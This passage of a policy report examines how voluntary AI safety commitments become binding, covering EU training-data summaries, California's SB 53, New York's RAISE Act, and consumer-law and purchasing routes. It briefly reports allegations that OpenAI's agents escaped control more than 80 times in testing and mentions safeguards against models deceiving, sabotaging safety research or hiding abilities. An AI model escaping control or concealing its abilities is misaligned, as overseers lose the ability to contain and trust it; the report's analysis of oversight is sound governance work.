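The January figure comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google Gemini 3 and Mistral its third series. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), none of these had a meaningful summary, and OpenAI and Google provided only a few lines in a model card. Five months of a legal duty without a penalty had produced almost nothing from the three companies, even though all of them had signed the EU code.

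The number then rose nearly eightfold by the first week in which fines were possible. The timing makes it very likely that the approaching fines contributed to the rise, although companies had also had more time to prepare, since the official template appeared only nine days before the duty began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one month after fines became possible.

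Progress since August is less clear. In August, the researchers had found 66% of the summaries they thought were due, and in December they had found 63%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers had searched more widely by December and some of the summaries they had newly found cover old Microsoft models, for which summaries aren't due until 2027.

The quality of the summaries is the bigger disappointment. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers gave most summaries a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness, and accused most providers of ticking boxes. The template includes a question about which websites a company's crawlers visited, but no provider had named them. In its document for the Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered one question about public data with the sentence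 "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as the required summary.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers that materially change their safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified what had changed and in which direction. The accounts failed to do so for 60% of the material changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and for 67% in five revisions afterwards.

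Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Language models also did much of the coding, with no second human coder. Still, the result is easy to explain, because the law requires a company to say why it changed its framework but not to list the changes. A company can comply with a paragraph about its new approach. Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. The authorities should look more closely at xAI, which made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of them. Whether it broke the law depends on how the statute defines a large developer and a material modification.

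There is much less evidence on severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess how the new requirements affect risk management or actual harm, and most of what providers have since sent to the AI Office is confidential. So far, the threat of fines has made companies publish documents they had been withholding, but nobody has shown that it made a model safer.

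### Law for the duty, a code for the detail

The EU's compromise puts the duty in law and the method for meeting it in a code that experts can revise. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law as the closest precedent, since they also tie voluntary commitments to regulatory oversight. Separating the duty from the method answers the objection that binding rules are hard to update fairly well, because experts can replace an outdated test without amending a statute, and a company with a better method is free to use it.

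The EU code's main weakness is that AI companies help to write the detail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes the code as "written with extensive input from AI companies". Independent experts drafted it, but campaigners believe industry had better access to them. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites a report titled "Coded for privileged access" by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying. The human rights group WITNESS criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" during the drafting.

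In March 2025 some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the third draft of the code heavily watered down the requirement to test models for risks to society and fundamental rights (Fortune, 2025). In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and their colleagues asked the Commission to reject any code that did not reflect the Act's principles. Copyright holders complained in the same week that the draft's standards were too low to help them. Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting warned that leaving certain risks out of the code could mislead providers about their duties under the Act (5Rights Foundation, *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants*, 2025).

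Meta thought the code went too far and these critics thought it didn't go far enough, but they could both be right about different parts of the text. The code could include too little on fundamental rights and also go beyond what the law requires on incidents. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't prove that the drafters found the right balance.

Excluding companies from the drafting would be a mistake, because they know best how their models are trained and which tests are practical. A better safeguard is to publish every company's comments on each draft, next to the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The public authority should also be willing to use its power to refuse a weak code. WITNESS and others want the three chapters updated separately, which would at least prevent a company from trading a concession on copyright for one on safety.

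### Which commitments most need binding force

The case for making a commitment legally binding is strongest when a breach would hurt outsiders, rivals would profit from it, and nobody outside the company would notice. The case is weakest when the company has its own reasons to comply, or when experts don't yet agree on good practice.

| Commitment | Make it binding? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an authority's questions and give it access | Yes | Companies have most reason to refuse when something has gone wrong |
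| Report serious incidents, including those in tests before release | Yes | The victims may be strangers, and the company may be the only one that knows the cause |
| Protect model weights to a basic standard | Yes | Theft endangers everyone, and outsiders can see almost nothing |
| Publish a safety framework and list every change to it | Yes | It costs little, and companies tend to leave out the weakenings |
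| Hold back a model above a risk limit | Yes, but start with each company's own published limit | Competition punishes the company that waits, but there is no agreed common limit yet |
| Use a particular test or safeguard | No, leave it to a code | The best methods change too quickly |
| Fund research on society's problems | No | A company that does less of it endangers nobody |

If a legislature can agree on only one of these, it should give an authority the power to demand evidence. The authority could then find out how badly the other promises are failing and which of them the law should cover next.

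## Legal routes from a voluntary code to a mandatory one

California and the EU have both put legal force behind voluntary AI promises. California makes large developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, while the EU sets duties in law and accepts a code as one way to meet them. A government can also write detailed rules for every company, or use existing laws on consumer protection, contracts and public purchasing to enforce companies' promises.

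### Making companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both laws build on the central practice of the Seoul commitments, publishing a framework for severe risks, and add a legal duty to follow that framework.

The laws cover frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a start-up with little revenue is exempt from most of them, however capable its model is. New York adopted California's revenue threshold in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

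| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
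| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office |

California's deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the developer discovers it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's 72-hour deadline looks much stricter, as Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly could gain weeks, so whoever enforces the law should ask when the company first had the relevant facts.

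New York will also accept incident reports from the public, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. University researchers have no formal channel in the EU for complaints about model providers. They could use New York's to report an incident, though probably not a missing test. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers in California to give the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This gives the state some information about an activity that outsiders hardly see. The public will learn much less, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised, combined figures, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

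SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report a danger to the public or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not clearly cover employees who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR, an issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

Both laws were weakened before they took effect. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current amounts.

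The federal government could still override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes Congress or a judge, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal AI bill that was still before Congress that month (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Short of an override, New York's new office can accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

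### The first alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul frameworks, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

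Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found that this model lacked that ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

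Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the documents unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a company that explains its rule only when it releases the model can choose the explanation that permits the release. California could reduce this problem by holding companies to the ordinary meaning of their frameworks unless they published a clarification before the release.

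A second accusation, in September, was easier to check. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to give the model a tier from one to three for each.

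The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was complying with the law and cited its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework. Those assessments do not cover loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face intrusion had made prominent. OpenAI could perhaps argue that it had assigned the tiers internally and was not required to publish them. Unless that argument holds, the accusation looks fairly strong, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

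### How easy can a framework be?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 leaves it "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". A developer that promises an outside evaluator 30 days with each model and provides only 22 may owe a penalty for breaking its framework. But if it had promised to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and never arranged any, it would probably have complied. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the framework vaguer.

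A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. OpenAI might have avoided the February dispute by narrowing the relevant sentence before the release. California would then have had a record of the change, but no obvious power to stop it.

California's fines add little pressure. An analysis for the state legislature confirms that the $1 million maximum covers a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke the law three times, and the state counts each release as one violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. A company that considers only the fine would not spend $10 million on a safeguard to avoid it, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum for a large company can be hundreds of times higher.

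California could fix much of this without writing detailed tests into law. It could require every framework to include certain commitments, such as outside testing before release, and let a state body reject frameworks that are too vague. OpenAI might support at least some tightening, since in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

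### Accepting a code as evidence

EU law requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, so a provider cannot weaken its obligations by writing itself an easy framework. The duty applies whether or not the provider uses the EU code to show that it complies.

The AI Act allows providers to rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard on the subject. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

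A harmonised standard gives a provider more legal protection than a code. A provider that follows a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A code gives no such presumption. If the AI Office doubts that a signatory's tests were good enough, the signatory can cite the code, but the office may still conclude that the tests fell short of the law.

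A weak standard would therefore do more damage than a weak code. Companies can help write standards, as they helped with the code, and the technical committees get less public attention than the code's drafting did. Small firms and campaign groups also struggle to spare experts for years of meetings. Anyone who cares what the EU code requires should probably already be following the work on its replacement.

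Replacing the code with standards may take a long time. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because standards were late. In the meantime, the code will probably remain the main practical guide for model providers.

This route leaves out any promise that goes beyond the Act, which is why the dispute over tests before release matters so much.

### Writing the same rules for everyone

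Article 56 of the AI Act previously let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The AI Omnibus, a law of 8 July 2026 that simplified several parts of the Act, removed this power. According to the amendment, codes have limited legal effect, so the Commission does not need a formal legal act to approve them. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

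General validity would probably not have forced Meta to follow the code, because the Act let providers that rejected an approved code prove compliance in other ways. Still, the Commission can no longer threaten to give the code general validity when a company refuses to sign.

The Omnibus left in place a more useful power, Article 56(9), which lets the Commission write common rules on how to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would apply to both signatories and non-signatories. The EU would not need a new statute, though member states' representatives would have a say through a committee.

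The Commission would face two obstacles in using this power. It has already declared the code adequate, so it would have to explain what had changed, for example by citing new evidence that the code's rules on testing had failed. The provision also sets a deadline of 2 August 2025 for finishing the code, and a company might argue that the whole power lapsed on that date, though the deadline probably concerns only an unfinished code. The amended provision on labelling AI-made content avoids this uncertainty by granting a similar power without a date.

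Common rules also could not create new duties. They could specify how a provider should test for systemic risk, but a rule on a subject outside Articles 53 and 55 would require amending the Act. The EU legislated for carmakers in 2009, when it replaced their voluntary promise with binding targets.

Making a code mandatory removes the advantage a company gains by refusing to sign. It also removes much of the code's flexibility, because officials have to choose one method that suits both large developers and small open-source ones. If the code is working for its signatories, a government may do better to keep it voluntary and put pressure on the companies that haven't signed.

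### Holding companies to what they told the public

Consumer law can apply to a developer's voluntary promise even if no AI law mentions it, because businesses generally may not mislead their customers. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair and unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones. Both the state and private groups used it against AI developers in November 2026, and both cases are undecided.

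Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

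Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over practices they call unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence and of AI that improves itself, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the day after the suit was filed, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

This suit goes far beyond enforcing a code, because the groups argue mainly that the companies should not be doing something they admit is dangerous, rather than that they broke a promise. A judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a general law on business practices. The law also requires private plaintiffs, but not the Attorney General, to show that they lost money or property.

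California's own case is closer to enforcing a promise. While investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, the state demanded information from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It then sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a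 problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws. The state probably chose the older laws partly because SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas the state wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models. Florida also used general law when it sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer law, among other remedies, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

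California's experience also suggests that evidence can be slow to arrive. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

Consumer law works best for enforcing a voluntary code when a company has made a specific claim about its current practice, such as "Independent experts test every model before release", which is either true or false. A promise to support testing "where appropriate" is much harder to call misleading, and a company that says nothing has made no promise to enforce. Companies may therefore respond to lawsuits by saying less, unless another law requires them to disclose what they do.

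### Contracts and government purchasing

A government can also bargain for a binding promise when a company needs something from it. California did this in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business. After investigating for a year and a half, the state secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office summarised one concession as "safety will be prioritized". About a year later, it sued OpenAI for putting growth ahead of safety. A negotiated promise needs wording as precise as any other, and the state may not get a second chance to bargain.

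The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office a new power to make a company's commitments binding. The company can offer them when the office investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot the company has built on its own model. A company that breaks them faces a fine and can also owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that would be up to about €2.7 million a day. The Commission already had a similar power over commitments from model providers.

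Purchasing rules can work faster than either of the other routes. A health ministry could choose to buy models only from providers that have signed a particular version of a code and can show an outside evaluator's statement for the model on offer. If the provider breaks the terms, the ministry can withhold payment or cancel the contract. The AI Act requires the AI Office to promote good practice in public purchasing of AI, but that provision doesn't require any government to buy only from signatories.

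Making compliance with the code a condition of government contracts has little effect on a company that sells nothing to governments. A ministry that depends on one provider may also be reluctant to cancel its contract, and a new government can drop the condition. Private customers can set the same condition, and for many developers a few large banks may be more important customers than a ministry.

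### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who it covers | Speed | Penalty | Who checks | How easily it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to follow one's own framework, as in SB 53 | Large frontier developers | About three months from signature to effect | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Very easily, because the company can rewrite its framework |
| A legal duty with a code as evidence, as in the EU | All providers on the market, with extra duties for the most capable models | Two years from the Act's entry into force to the first power to fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office | Less easily, because the duty stays even if the code changes |
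| The government's own detailed rules | All providers under the law | Probably months if the power exists, years if not | Whatever the law sets | A regulator | Only if the government changes the rules |
| Consumer law | Companies that made misleading claims or acted unfairly | A suit can start at once but may last years | Court orders and fines | A court, using evidence the parties obtain | Easily, because the company can stop making the claim |
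| Contracts and purchasing | Companies that want the deal | As soon as the next contract | Loss of the contract, or an agreed payment | The buyer or an evaluator it accepts | Easily, when the contract comes up for renewal |

The commitment drafted earlier gives an outside evaluator access to a model at least 30 days before its public release. Under SB 53, it would bind only developers that had included it in their own frameworks. California requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that they were not involved.

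In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, but doesn't require them to use outside testers. If the code contained the 30-day rule, a signatory that allowed only 22 days would have trouble using the code as evidence of compliance. A non-signatory could still argue that its internal tests were just as good. Common rules could require outside testing, though a provider might challenge that requirement as going beyond the Act.

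Consumer law would help only if the developer had told the public that it gave evaluators 30 days. A purchasing condition could take effect with the next contract, and the buyer would only have to check the evaluator's signed statement. But the developer could still release the same model to everyone else without such a statement.

The EU's approach is the best starting point for this commitment, with one change to the law. The statute should require adequate outside testing before release, and the code should set the number of days and the kinds of access, details that will need regular revision. Even before that change, governments can ask for the evaluator's statement when they buy a model.
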